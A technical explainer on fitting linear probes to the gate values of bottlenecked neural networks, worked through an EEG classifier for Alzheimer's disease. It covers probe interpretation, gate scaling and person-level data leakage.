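# Linear probes on a learned gating layer: testing whether a bottlenecked network's selections carry class information

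## Gating layers, bottlenecks and linear probes

A neural network classifier passes an input, such as an image or a medical recording, through a series of layers to produce a label. Each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones. Some networks contain a gating layer, which computes a number for each part of the input to control how much of that part reaches later layers. To test whether these selections differ between classes, researchers can train a linear probe, a second and much simpler classifier, on the gating layer's numbers.

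The method takes little compute because it needs only stored gate values, labels and a fit with a few dozen parameters. Interpreting the score is harder, because a high one does not prove that the network decides by its selections. In some networks, the classifier never receives the gate values. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe such a network in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, for diagnosis from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Among other tests, they probed its gates for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Their formulas define a gating layer in roughly its simplest form.

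### The gating layer

An EEG recording has C channels, roughly one per electrode. An earlier part of the network, the backbone, turns each channel into a row of features. Call the table of these rows H, and the row for channel j H[j]. The gating layer computes

g = σ(MLP(H))

Here MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network (two layers in this design) that puts out one score per channel. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) squeezes each score into the range between 0 and 1. Each g[j] is a gate value, and the list of all C of them for one example is the gate vector. The network then averages the feature rows, each multiplied by its gate:

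e = (1/C) Σ g[j] H[j]

The result, e, is the gated summary. With three channels and two features per channel (the numbers are invented) the computation looks like this:

| Channel | Features H[j] | Score from the MLP | Gate g[j] | g[j] H[j] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.2 | 0.90 | (1.80, 0.45) |
| 2 | (−1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 0.50 | (−0.50, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.5, −2.0) | −2.2 | 0.10 | (0.05, −0.20) |

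The last column sums to (1.35, 0.75), and dividing by three gives e = (0.45, 0.25). Channel 1 dominates the summary, and channel 3 contributes very little.

The divisor is the number of channels, not the sum of the gates, so halving every gate halves e. The summary therefore reflects the overall level of the gates as well as their pattern. One gate being high doesn't force the others to be low, so all three could be near 1 at once.

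However, the summary does not preserve the gate vector. With the same features, gates of (0.96, 0.67, 0.20) also give exactly (0.45, 0.25). Real feature rows are far longer than two numbers, which makes such coincidences rarer for a fixed H, but different gates and features can still give the same product. A product of 1.80 can come from a gate of 0.9 on a feature of 2.0 or a gate of 0.6 on a feature of 3.0, and a layer that receives only the summary has no way to distinguish them.

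The formula also allows the gates to be the same for every recording. Wang, Yu and colleagues train their gates with two penalties, one on the gates' total magnitude and one on changes in the gates when the recording changes slightly, and they prove that a small constant gate vector satisfies both. Such a vector selects the same channels for every patient, so a probe trained on it would have no class information to use.

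### The same device in other networks

Gates of this form became common in image recognition. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) average each channel of an image network (the output of one learned filter) to a single number, pass these averages through a two-layer network ending in a sigmoid, and multiply each channel by its resulting value. They chose a sigmoid so that the gate could emphasise several channels at once. They also reported that gate values depend little on class in early layers but strongly in later ones, which is the dependence a gate probe is meant to measure. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) still builds on the same pooled averages and sigmoid.

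A feature-selection mask is a gate that takes only two values, 1 for the parts the network keeps and 0 for the parts it drops. Rationale methods in language processing use this kind of gate, training a selector to pick a subset of the input that suffices for the prediction.

The gates in a mixture-of-experts model choose which of many small sub-networks, called experts, process each token (a word or piece of a word). *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) describes how a router sets these gates. The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix to get one score, or logit, per expert. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The router keeps the k largest probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1 again, which gives the gate weights on the chosen experts' outputs. With four experts, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and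 k = 2, the gate weights are 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. Unlike sigmoid gates, these gates compete, because one expert's weight can increase only if another's decreases.

Recurrent models, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running state h along, gate over time. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, a widely used model of this type, show that in the simplest case its selection mechanism reduces to

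g_t = σ(Linear(x_t)), h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

where x_t is the current item. Suppose the state is 4 and the new item is 10. A gate of 0.1 moves the state to 4.6, and a gate of 0.9 moves it to 9.4. As the gate approaches 0 the model ignores the item, and as it approaches 1 the model wipes its state and starts again from the item. Full-size Mamba models have many such gates per layer, so that every token has a gate vector of its own.

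### The bottleneck

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks rescale the channels and then pass all of them on. The EEG network does something stricter. It puts a bottleneck between the selection and the classifier, meaning a stage that limits what can get through, by its size, by a penalty on information, or by both. The path runs

H → e → z → ŷ

where ŷ is the prediction and z is a list of 64 numbers. A small network reads e and puts out, for each of the 64, the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. During training the network draws z at random from these distributions, and the classifier predicts the label from the draw. (The full design has a second set of gates, over time segments, with its own summary, and merges the two sets of Gaussians into one.)

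The penalty on information works through these distributions. For each number in z, with mean μ and variance s², the network pays

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian, one with mean 0 and variance 1. If the network puts out mean 0 and variance 1 for every recording, the penalty is zero and z is pure noise. To convey anything the means have to move with the input, or the variances have to shrink, and both cost something: a mean of 2 with a variance of 0.25 costs about 2.3 nats (a bit is 0.69 nats). Training minimises the classification loss plus this penalty times a small constant, 0.0001 by default. Wang, Yu and colleagues prove that the average penalty is an upper limit on how much information about the input can affect the prediction. The proof covers the random draws used in training. At test time the network uses the means instead,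 and the limit no longer strictly applies, though the classifier still has nothing to go on except z.

The network computes the gate vector from H, then uses H and the gate vector together to compute e. It does not use the gate vector again, and the classifier receives neither the gate vector nor e. A probe on the gate vector therefore reads from a side branch of the network, while the classifier is at the end of the main path.

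### The linear probe

The linear probe in its present form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They take a trained network, leave its weights alone, record the numbers h at some layer for many inputs, and fit

f(h) = softmax(W h + b)

to predict the labels. W and b, the probe's weights and offsets, are the only things that training adjusts. With two classes the formula comes down to logistic regression. On a gate vector it reads p = σ(w·g + b), with one weight per gate and one offset, so that a gate of 58 values needs a probe of 59 parameters. The fit minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples.

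Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and an unlucky starting point can't explain a poor result, as it could with a deeper probe. No training signal flows back from the probe into the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which measure at many places without changing what they measure. They consider the score on held-out examples more meaningful than the score on the training set, because a probe with too many inputs can memorise its training examples. The usual score for diagnosis tasks is balanced accuracy, which is the fraction of each class that the probe classifies correctly, averaged over the classes. Chance level is 1 divided by the number of classes.

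The score measures linear separability, or how well a single flat boundary through the space of gate values divides the classes. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) interprets accuracy near 50% on its two-class probes as a sign of little linear separability. Gate values can still carry class information that a linear probe misses. For example, one gate might sit near 0.5 for every patient, and near 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, for healthy people. A histogram of its values would clearly distinguish the two groups, but their averages are the same, so the best weight that logistic regression can find is zero and the probe scores at chance.

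Linear separability can also rise while information falls. By the data-processing inequality, a later layer can't hold more information about the label than the layer that feeds it. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image network trained to tell 1,000 classes apart, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 31% after the last block. The layers put information that was already in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use.

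Whether a linear probe can do better on gates than on the features they came from depends on how the network computes the gates. Router logits are a linear function of the token's representation, so any linear probe on the logits is equivalent to a linear probe on that representation, and the logits can at best match it. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng found roughly this when they predicted which of six kinds of reasoning step a language model was writing. A probe on the 128 logits of the best single router layer reached a macro-F1 of 0.608 (a score averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect). A probe on the 2,048 numbers of the best layer of the model's main hidden state reached 0.658, and always guessing the most common step gave 0.096. This limit does not apply to gates computed by an MLP and a sigmoid. They can transform the features nonlinearly so that classes that are not linearly separable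 in H become separable in g, and a linear probe may then do better on g than on H.

### Three questions that one score seems to answer

The probe can show whether gate values differ by class, as far as the difference is linear. In a small example, Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, counted how often a language model used each of its experts on 80 prompts of four types (code, mathematics, stories and factual questions). Logistic regression on the counts alone identified the type with 92.5% accuracy, give or take 6.1 points across five test folds. Each fold held only 16 prompts, so a single mistake moves its score by about 6 points, but the result is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Avinash calls his analysis correlational and claims only that the routing patterns carry information about the task.

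Whether class information reaches the classifier depends on z, and the gate vector g can be a poor guide to this. In the three-channel example, the gate on channel 3 could be 0.9 for patients and 0.1 for everyone else while the features of channel 3 are all zero. A probe on the gates would be right every time, but none of that information would get into e, because zero multiplied by either gate value is still zero. The data-processing inequality implies that neither g nor z can hold more information about the label than H does, but it doesn't establish which of the two holds more, because neither is computed from the other alone. Finding out what reaches the classifier requires looking at the classifier's own accuracy or training another probe on z.

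Even if a linear probe can predict the diagnosis from the gate values, the classifier may not rely on them. Class information may reach z independently of the selection. If the features in H already differ between patients and healthy people, the summary will often differ too, even with every gate fixed at 0.5. In such a network, the gates might track the diagnosis accurately and still make no difference to any decision. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines a linear probe as a test of whether information is present in the hidden states, regardless of whether the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses the gates requires changing their values inside the running network and observing the output. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, use both methods on Mamba's gates, treating their probe scores as correlations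 and overwriting gate values to test for causes. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also intervene on their router, but still warn that the associations by themselves don't establish what an expert controls.

A probe can also fail on gates that the diagnosis depends on. For example, a gating layer could learn to shut out one noisy electrode in every recording, whether or not the recording came from a patient. The gate vector would then be constant, so a probe on it would score at chance, even though reopening that gate might ruin the diagnosis.

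## A worked case: probing the channel gate of an EEG classifier for Alzheimer's disease

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested their EEG network on six diagnosis tasks. In one, staging Alzheimer's disease, the channel gates were close to 1 for nearly everyone and did not seem to vary with the diagnosis. Either the design couldn't detect signs of Alzheimer's, or the four stages were too hard to tell apart. To find out which, they retrained the network on a simpler version of the task and fitted a linear probe to its gates.

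### How a recording becomes a diagnosis

The network consists of a frozen backbone and a trainable head. The backbone is CodeBrain, a general-purpose EEG model with about 15 million parameters. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained it on roughly 9,246 hours of recordings from 19 electrodes, without using any diagnoses. They divided each channel into one-second patches, and a separate model gave every patch two codes, one for the shape of its waveform and one for its frequencies. CodeBrain then learned to predict the codes of hidden patches from the visible ones. Its output is a table with one feature vector for each patch of each channel.

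Ma and colleagues retrain the whole model for every new task, whereas Wang, Yu and colleagues train only the head and keep the rest of the model fixed. In the second approach, a recording therefore produces the same features whatever labels the head is learning.

The channel gates and the time gates each lead to their own set of Gaussians for the 64 numbers in z. Wang, Yu and colleagues call these two sets experts (they have nothing to do with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model). The head merges them separately for each number in z:

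1/s² = 1 + a_t/s_t² + a_c/s_c²

μ = s² (a_t μ_t/s_t² + a_c μ_c/s_c²)

Here μ_t and s_t² are the mean and variance from the time expert, μ_c and s_c² are those from the channel expert, and a_t and a_c are learned weights between 0 and 1. The 1 in the first formula represents a standard Gaussian, which pulls the merged mean towards 0. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the time expert has mean 3 and variance 0.5, and the channel expert has mean 1 and variance 0.25. Then 1/s² = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and μ = (3 + 2)/4 = 1.25. The channel expert counts twice as much as the time expert because its variance is half as large. If its variance rose to 5, its term in the first formula would fall from 2 to 0.1, and the channel expert would hardly affect z.

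The experts are weighted because they use the same features and so tend to make the same errors. Giving each full weight would make the merged distribution too confident. Wang, Yu and colleagues show that in a simple Gaussian case, the right weight is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. The weight is 0.5 when the errors are identical.

The channel gates can therefore affect a diagnosis only through the channel expert, which shares its influence on z with the time expert.

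### Four stages and gates near 1

The staging data came from 108 people in four groups: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, subjective cognitive decline (people who notice a decline that standard tests don't confirm) and healthy controls. Each recording had 58 channels, so the network had 58 channel gates. Wang, Yu and colleagues cut the recordings into about 11,700 training windows, 2,500 validation windows and 2,500 test windows, and kept each person's windows in a single set.

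The data are private, and the diagnoses drew partly on clinicians' review of the EEG. Wang, Yu and colleagues did not formally check whether the groups differed in recording site or demographics, and they ask readers to keep this in mind. If the patients were older than the controls, for example, both the network and a probe could score well by detecting signs of age.

Over three seeds, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 38.5 ± 4.1%, against a chance level of 25%. No other model in the comparison did better, although BIOT, an older EEG model, had the same average. With a different backbone, CBraMod, the same head scored 26.1 ± 5.4%, barely above chance.

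Before looking at the gates, Wang, Yu and colleagues registered a prediction from the clinical literature that channels at the back of the head would get higher gates than channels at the front. The opposite happened in all three seeds. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread) was −6.54 ± 4.46, but even a tiny difference can produce a huge effect size if the gates vary even less. In the seed they plotted, the average gate in each of five scalp regions was within about 0.05 of 1 for all four groups.

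They took the near-identical averages as a sign that the selector did not discriminate between the groups. This is plausible, but averages near 1 don't prove it. Suppose one channel's gate averaged 0.990 in controls and 0.980 in patients, and varied by 0.001 within each group. On a plot with an axis from 0 to 1, the two bars would look equal, yet a linear probe could separate the groups perfectly. Regional averages can also hide shifts in opposite directions at neighbouring electrodes.

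### The retrained network and its probe

For the simpler task, Wang, Yu and colleagues dropped the two intermediate groups and trained new networks to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They kept the 58 channels, the frozen CodeBrain backbone and the default training settings, and again put each person's windows in only one set. The test set contained 751 windows from patients and 784 from controls. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 58 channel gates of each trained network.

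| Seed | Balanced accuracy of the probe | Channels with the largest weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 0.948 | POz (−), CP2 (−), PO4 (+), P8 (+), TP8 (−) |
| 2025 | 0.979 | T8 (−), O2 (−), TP8 (−), AF3 (−), F3 (−) |
| 3407 | 0.888 | CP2 (−), O1 (+), TP7 (+), AF4 (−), F3 (−) |

A minus sign means a higher gate value pushes the probe towards "control", and a plus sign means it pushes the probe towards "Alzheimer's". The letters in a channel's name give its place on the scalp (F for frontal, C for central, T for temporal, P for parietal, O for occipital, with combinations for places in between). Odd numbers are on the left and even numbers on the right.

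The probe averaged 93.8% across the three seeds. Wang, Yu and colleagues don't report the networks' own accuracy alongside it, but in their comparison of different heads, this design scored 77.4 ± 4.8% on a task labelled "AD binary". This is almost certainly the same task, because the backbone and the number of seeds match and they describe no other two-class Alzheimer's task. However, they don't confirm that the score comes from the same trained networks or break it down by seed. We can therefore compare the averages, which are about 16 points apart, but we can't check whether the seed with the best probe also had the best classifier.

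The comparison of heads also helps with the question of task difficulty:

| Head on the frozen CodeBrain backbone | Four stages (chance 25%) | Alzheimer's or control (chance 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, no gates | 28.5 ± 4.1% | 75.2 ± 1.6% |
| Gates, no Gaussian bottleneck | 31.3 ± 3.1% | 75.6 ± 3.6% |
| Gates and bottleneck, both weights fixed at 1 | 34.0 ± 1.6% | 77.5 ± 2.6% |
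| Gates and bottleneck, learned weights (the full design) | 38.5 ± 4.1% | 77.4 ± 4.8% |

All four heads did far better on two classes than on four, and the higher chance level explains only part of the improvement. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the full design rises from 0.18 on four classes to 0.55 on two, and the linear classifier from 0.05 to 0.50. The four-stage task is much harder with or without gates, which is good evidence that the low accuracy on staging came largely from the task. This evidence doesn't depend on the probe.

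### Reading the weights and the correlations

No channel is among the top five in all three seeds, but CP2, TP8 and F3 each appear in two, with the same sign both times. Random choice of five channels out of 58 for each seed would give about 1.3 shared channels on average, summed over the three pairs of seeds, so three shared channels is only weak evidence of a stable pattern.

Large weights are also a poor guide to which gates differ between the groups. One reason, given in the EEG study *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*, is that channels vary by different amounts, so a channel with small fluctuations may need a large weight to have any effect. Another is correlation between channels, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* notes for brain scans. Suppose gate 1 is a class signal plus noise,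 and gate 2 is the same noise alone. The best linear probe subtracts gate 2 from gate 1, with weights of 1 and −1, so gate 2 gets as large a weight as gate 1 even though its values are the same in both classes.

Both studies use a correction that goes back to *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). It multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs:

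a = Σw

If the signal and the noise in the example are independent and each has variance 1, then Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and a is (1, 0), which correctly gives the second gate a value of zero. Wang, Yu and colleagues rank channels by the size of their uncorrected weights.

They also compared the gates one channel at a time, which avoids this problem. Averaged over the seeds, the 15 channels that differed most all had higher gates in controls than in patients, by 0.13 to 0.23. These gates can't all have been saturated near 1, as they were in the four-stage network. The 15 channels span the frontal, central, parietal, temporal-parietal and occipital scalp, which Wang, Yu and colleagues consider consistent with Alzheimer's as a diffuse disease. Only six of the 12 channels in the probe's top fives are among these 15. One of the six, TP7, has a positive weight in seed 3407, so a higher gate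 there shifts the probe's output towards Alzheimer's, although its average gate across seeds is higher in controls.

All 15 differences go in the same direction, so the probe's result may depend partly on how open the gates are overall, not only on which channels the network selects. Subtracting each gate vector's mean before fitting the probe would help separate the two.

Wang, Yu and colleagues also report correlations between pairs of gates. For eight pairs of one frontal and one parietal channel, including F3 with P3 and F8 with P6, the two gates tended to rise and fall together in controls, but in patients one tended to rise when the other fell. The correlation was lower in patients by 0.84 to 1.13 on average. They point out that the architecture doesn't force this pattern, and that it broadly fits earlier reports of disrupted links between frontal and parietal areas in Alzheimer's disease.

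Seven of the eight reversals involve either P3 or P6, so they are less independent than they look. They are also among the largest differences from 1,653 possible pairs, and Wang, Yu and colleagues give no significance test for them. The reversals don't explain the probe's score, which could have been just as high without them, because logistic regression adds up the gates with fixed weights and has no term for the product of two gates. If two gates had the same averages in both groups and differed only in the sign of their correlation, a linear probe on those two gates would score at chance.

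The difference in time gates between patients and controls was not consistent across seeds. With seed 42, the gates were higher on average for patients (0.877 against 0.826), but with seed 2025 they were slightly higher for controls (0.976 against 0.970). With seed 3407, they were close to 1 for everyone. The differences for seeds 42 and 2025 were both statistically significant, so a significant difference in one trained network may not reappear in another.

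### What the published account leaves out

Wang, Yu and colleagues do not state which windows they used to fit the probe and which to score it. Presumably they fitted it on the training patients and scored it on the 1,535 test windows, but they may have split the test windows between the two steps or used the same windows for both. They kept patients separate when training the network, but may not have done so for the probe. This could change the probe's score substantially, because gates can also identify individual people.

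The paper doesn't mention regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, or whether the gates were rescaled before fitting the probe. Both choices affect the score and the ranking of channels. The paper also reports no control, such as the same probe trained with shuffled labels or on the gates of an untrained head. Without a control, it is hard to tell how much of the 93.8% reflects what the network learned.

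Finally, they report no intervention on the two-class network. They did override the time gates in networks for depression and cerebrovascular disease, but those results don't carry over to the channel gates of an Alzheimer's network.

### The probe was on a different network

Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the failure on four stages reflects the granularity of the task and doesn't mean that the bottleneck can't capture signs of Alzheimer's. They still count their anatomical prediction as rejected, because the pattern they found is spread over the scalp rather than concentrated at the back.

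Using the probe to support this conclusion is a problem because its gates came from retrained networks. The four-stage and two-class networks share a design and backbone, but their gating layers learned different weights from different labels and different groups of people. A probe on one network is therefore evidence about that network's gates only. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the original network and its training data as well as on the probe, and cites earlier work that limits such conclusions to particular trained models rather than architectures.

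The retrained networks show that this design can learn gates that differ between patients and controls, provided the probe's score holds up on new patients. They also show that information separating the two groups was available to the four-stage networks. Every gate is computed from CodeBrain's features, and CodeBrain was frozen, so the same recordings gave the same features in both experiments. The linear classifier in the table above, which has no gates, had already shown that this information was available by scoring 75.2% on the same features. Whether the four-stage gates used any of it remains unknown, because a probe on different gates can't test that.

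Guessing the answer from the training task would be risky, because a probe may find information that the network had no reason to learn. Belinkov describes a study in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained language networks on data where some property of the sentences never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the networks' internal values.

A direct test would take little compute, because the networks need no retraining. The steps are to record the 58 channel gates of the three original four-stage networks for patients and controls only, fit the same logistic regression on the training set, and score it on people it had not seen. The probe can use two labels even though the networks learned four, because, as Alain and Bengio note, a probe can predict labels other than those of the network's own task. A second probe with all four labels, and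 a chance level of 25%, could test whether the gates also distinguish the intermediate stages.

If the two-label probe did well, the four-stage gates would carry information about Alzheimer's despite their near-constant values, and the plots of regional averages would have been misleading. If it scored at chance while the same probe succeeded on the two-class networks, retraining would be the more likely source of the class differences. Even then, the four-stage gates could differ in ways a linear probe misses, such as the correlation reversals, so those correlations would be worth comparing in the original networks too.

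## Choosing the gate values and splitting the data

Fitting a probe to the four-stage gates, or to any gates, first requires choosing which values to record, how to scale them, and which people to hold out for the test. Each choice can change the probe's score by tens of points without any change to the network.

### Logits, gate values or a binary pattern

An analyst can record sigmoid gates as the MLP's scores (the logits), the gate values g, or a binary pattern of open and closed gates, made by thresholding g at a value such as 0.5.

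Gate values are the sensible default because the network applies them directly to its features. Logits, which equal ln(g/(1 − g)), exaggerate differences between gates that are almost fully open or shut. Raising a gate from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 4.6 to its logit, as does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999. A linear probe on logits treats these steps alike, although the first nearly doubles the channel's contribution to the summary and the second adds only 1%. This matters when the probe adds up many gates, but not when it uses a single gate, since the sigmoid preserves order and any threshold on the logit has an equivalent on the gate value. If a probe does well on the logits and badly on the gate values, the MLP has probably computed a class difference that the sigmoid then flattened.

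A binary pattern can show whether the network opens different gates for different classes, but not how far they open. It suits a test of whether the choice of inputs gives away the label. For sigmoid gates, however, the result depends on a threshold that the network doesn't have. Wang and colleagues also trained their design to detect abnormal recordings in TUAB, a public collection of hospital EEGs from 2,329 people. Over the parietal and occipital channels, the average gate was 0.24 to 0.25 for abnormal recordings and 0.15 to 0.16 for normal ones. A threshold of 0.5 would close most of these gates in both groups and erase the difference, while a threshold of 0.2 might keep much of it.

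In a mixture-of-experts model, the threshold is part of the network, because the router discards all but the top k experts. Adding the same constant to all of an example's router logits changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the choice of experts. If every logit were 3 points higher for one class, a probe on the logits could be perfect even though the router treated both classes identically. Subtracting each example's average logit before fitting removes this offset.

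Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, used both versions on image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts. They counted which images the router sent to each expert and found that many experts received mostly images of animate things or mostly images of inanimate things. The logits gave finer information, since every image has a logit for every expert, including those that never process it. In the four-expert network, 66 properties derived from human judgments (such as "animal-related" or "metallic") explained 42% to 54% of the variance in the logits, but only 13% to 20% of the variance in how strongly the experts responded. The most important properties also often differed between the two. For one expert, the top property was "animal-related" for the gate and "fine-grained pattern" for the response. A probe on router logits or routing patterns is therefore evidence about what the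 router selects, but can be a poor guide to what the selected part does.

### Recording the gates

Many networks compute their gates differently during training. Tangtartharakul and Storrs, for example, add random noise to the logits in training so that images spread more evenly over the experts. Suppose two experts have logits of 1.0 and 0.9, only one can take the last place, and the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 0.69. The expert with the lower logit is selected 46% of the time, so the recorded choice between them would be nearly random. The gates should therefore be recorded in evaluation mode, which switches such noise off.

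Evaluation mode also matters because their router contains batch normalisation. In training mode, this rescales each image's features using averages over the current batch, so an image's gates depend on the other images in the batch. If the analyst feeds in the test examples sorted by class, the gates can reflect that sorting. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored averages instead. In the EEG network, the random draw of z comes after the gates and can't affect them. But its training uses slightly altered copies of each window, so the gates for the probe should come from the originals.

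All the gate vectors for one probe should come from a single trained network with its weights frozen, because the same index can refer to a different component in a network trained from a new seed. For example, expert 3 in one mixture-of-experts model has no particular relation to expert 3 in another. Gates on EEG channels are an exception, since channel 12 is the same electrode in every network.

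Some networks compute a gate vector for every token or window, while the label belongs to a whole document or person. The gates can be averaged, but the result depends on whether this is done before or after the activation function. For example, two tokens with logits of 0 and 6 have sigmoid gate values of 0.50 and 0.998, which average 0.75. Averaging the logits first gives 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is 0.95. When Yarden and colleagues compared Mamba's average gates for relevant and irrelevant tokens, averaging after the activation function (a softplus in their models) produced artifacts, so they averaged the pre-activation values instead. Their other experiments gave equivalent results with either method.

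They probed the gate vector (128 gates per layer) at single tokens instead of averaging over tokens. Their task was to find one phone number in a long list, and they used the token at the last digit of each number. This works when the analyst knows which token matters, but an EEG recording has no such token. The Alzheimer's cohort has about 155 windows per person. Averaging the gates over these windows would give one steady vector per person, but it would dilute a gate that opens only during brief episodes. The alternative is to probe every window and then average the predicted probabilities for each person.

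### Standardising, and gates that hardly move

Standardising a gate means subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. It doesn't change which decisions a linear probe can express, because

w (g − m)/s + b = (w/s) g + (b − w m/s)

and so every probe on standardised gates has an equivalent on raw gates, with different weights. It can still change the result a great deal, because it changes which of these probes the fit finds.

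Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared two versions of a language model with about a billion parameters, one of which had a sigmoid gate on the output of its attention layers. At each layer they trained a linear probe to predict the next token from the hidden states, not the gate values. Between layers 8 and 28, the probes on the ungated model did far worse than those on the gated one, and worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The ungated model appeared to have lost the information.

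The ungated model, however, had a few very large hidden values, up to 17,536 compared with 378 in the gated model, and such different scales make a probe hard to train. When Kim and colleagues standardised each dimension and trained for the same time, most of the gap disappeared. Training for five epochs instead of one, at a lower learning rate, closed nearly all of the rest, so the information was already in the ungated model's hidden values.

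Sigmoid gates can't get that large, but they can vary by very little, and then standardising creates the opposite danger, because a probe can classify well using differences that barely change the gated summary. Suppose a saturated gate averages 0.9981 in patients and 0.9979 in controls, with a standard deviation of 0.00005 within each group. A threshold halfway between, at 0.9980, is two standard deviations from each average, so it classifies about 97.7% of examples correctly if the values follow a normal distribution. But moving the gate from one average to the other changes the channel's contribution by only 0.02%, and moving all 58 gates together would change the gated summary by the same percentage. The time gates in the network that Wang and colleagues trained for cerebrovascular disease were similarly saturated, with a mean of 0.998 and a standard deviation of about 0.00008.

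On the raw gate values, the ideal probe for this example has a weight of 80,000 (the difference between the averages divided by the variance). Ordinary regularisation prevents the fit from reaching it. Suppose there are 520 controls and 480 patients, and the fit adds half the squared weight to the total loss. The weight then ends up near 0.05, far too small to outweigh the slight majority of controls, so the probe classifies everyone as a control and its balanced accuracy is 50%. After standardising, a weight of about 9 is enough, so the penalty has little effect and balanced accuracy rises to nearly 97.7%.

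Leaving the gates unstandardised isn't a good safeguard, though. It hides small differences only by accident, depending on the penalty and the class sizes, and it can hide useful ones too. It is better to standardise and then repeat the probe on coarser versions of the gates:

| Version of the gate | Average in patients | Average in controls | Accuracy of the best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
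| Gate value | 0.9981 | 0.9979 | 97.7% |
| Logit | 6.26 | 6.16 | 97.7% |
| Rounded to two decimals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Open or closed at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Gate value plus random noise (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.9981 | 0.9979 | 50.4% |

Rounding can fail when a tiny difference straddles a boundary. Averages of 0.9949 and 0.9951 would round to 0.99 and 1.00, and the probe would do as well as before. Adding noise avoids this. Even if all 58 gates differed between the groups by 0.0002, independent noise of 0.01 on each would limit the best linear probe to about 53% accuracy. The coarse versions need standardising again before the fit, so that the penalty applies to them as it does to the originals.

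The file format can also round gates unintentionally. Just below 1, the common 16-bit floating-point format has steps of about 0.0005, so nearly all the values in the example would become the same number. Two analysts could then get 97.7% and about 50% from the same network because the second stored the gates in 16-bit format to save memory. Storing the logits in 32-bit format avoids this, and the analyst can calculate and round the gate values later.

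If a probe does well on the full values and falls to chance on the rounded ones, the gates differ by class, but by amounts that are unlikely to matter. A later layer could in principle amplify a very small change, and only an intervention on the gates can rule that out. This check matters most for the four-stage Alzheimer's gates, which were all close to 1. The two-class networks had gaps of up to 0.23 between patients and controls, so rounding to two decimals would probably affect that probe very little.

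### Gates that identify people

In diagnosis, the label applies to the person, so all of a person's windows share it. A probe that has learned to recognise someone's windows can therefore get their diagnosis right without detecting any sign of disease.

Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that this could happen with their gates. On TUAB, they tested how accurately a classifier could tell which person a window came from, using values taken from different points in the network. They compared a network that had an information bottleneck with a matched one that had none:

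| Values used to identify the person | Without the bottleneck | With the bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel gates | 43.1% | 30.9% |
| Means of z | not applicable | 21.1% |
| The network's final scores for the two classes | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Chance was 0.4%, which implies about 250 people. TUAB recordings have 16 channels, so even with the bottleneck, 16 gate values identified the right person in nearly a third of cases. Wang and colleagues describe the identity information as weakened but not removed, and they read the last row as a sign that the final decision contains almost none of it. The two final scores do contain almost none, but two numbers could hardly distinguish 250 people in any case, so the row doesn't show that identity has no influence on the diagnosis.

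A classifier cannot identify a person whose windows were absent from its training data, so these figures must come from a split with the same people in the training and test sets. They measure what a gate probe can learn under a random split of windows.

A two-class probe only has to put each person's typical gate vector on the correct side of its boundary, without identifying the person. With 58 gates and an offset, a linear probe can do this for any assignment of two labels to as many as 59 people, as long as their typical vectors don't line up in some special way. The two-class Alzheimer's task used only part of a cohort of 108 people. If the gate vectors for each person's windows stay close to that person's typical vector, splitting the windows at random could give a very high score even if the gates are unrelated to Alzheimer's. Refitting the probe with one random label per person would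 measure how high a score this effect can produce.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* that EEG studies have commonly divided windows at random. They asked whether high accuracy in such studies might come from patterns specific to each person. According to *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, a study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease, Brookshire and colleagues also found that papers often don't make clear whether the test participants were new to the model.

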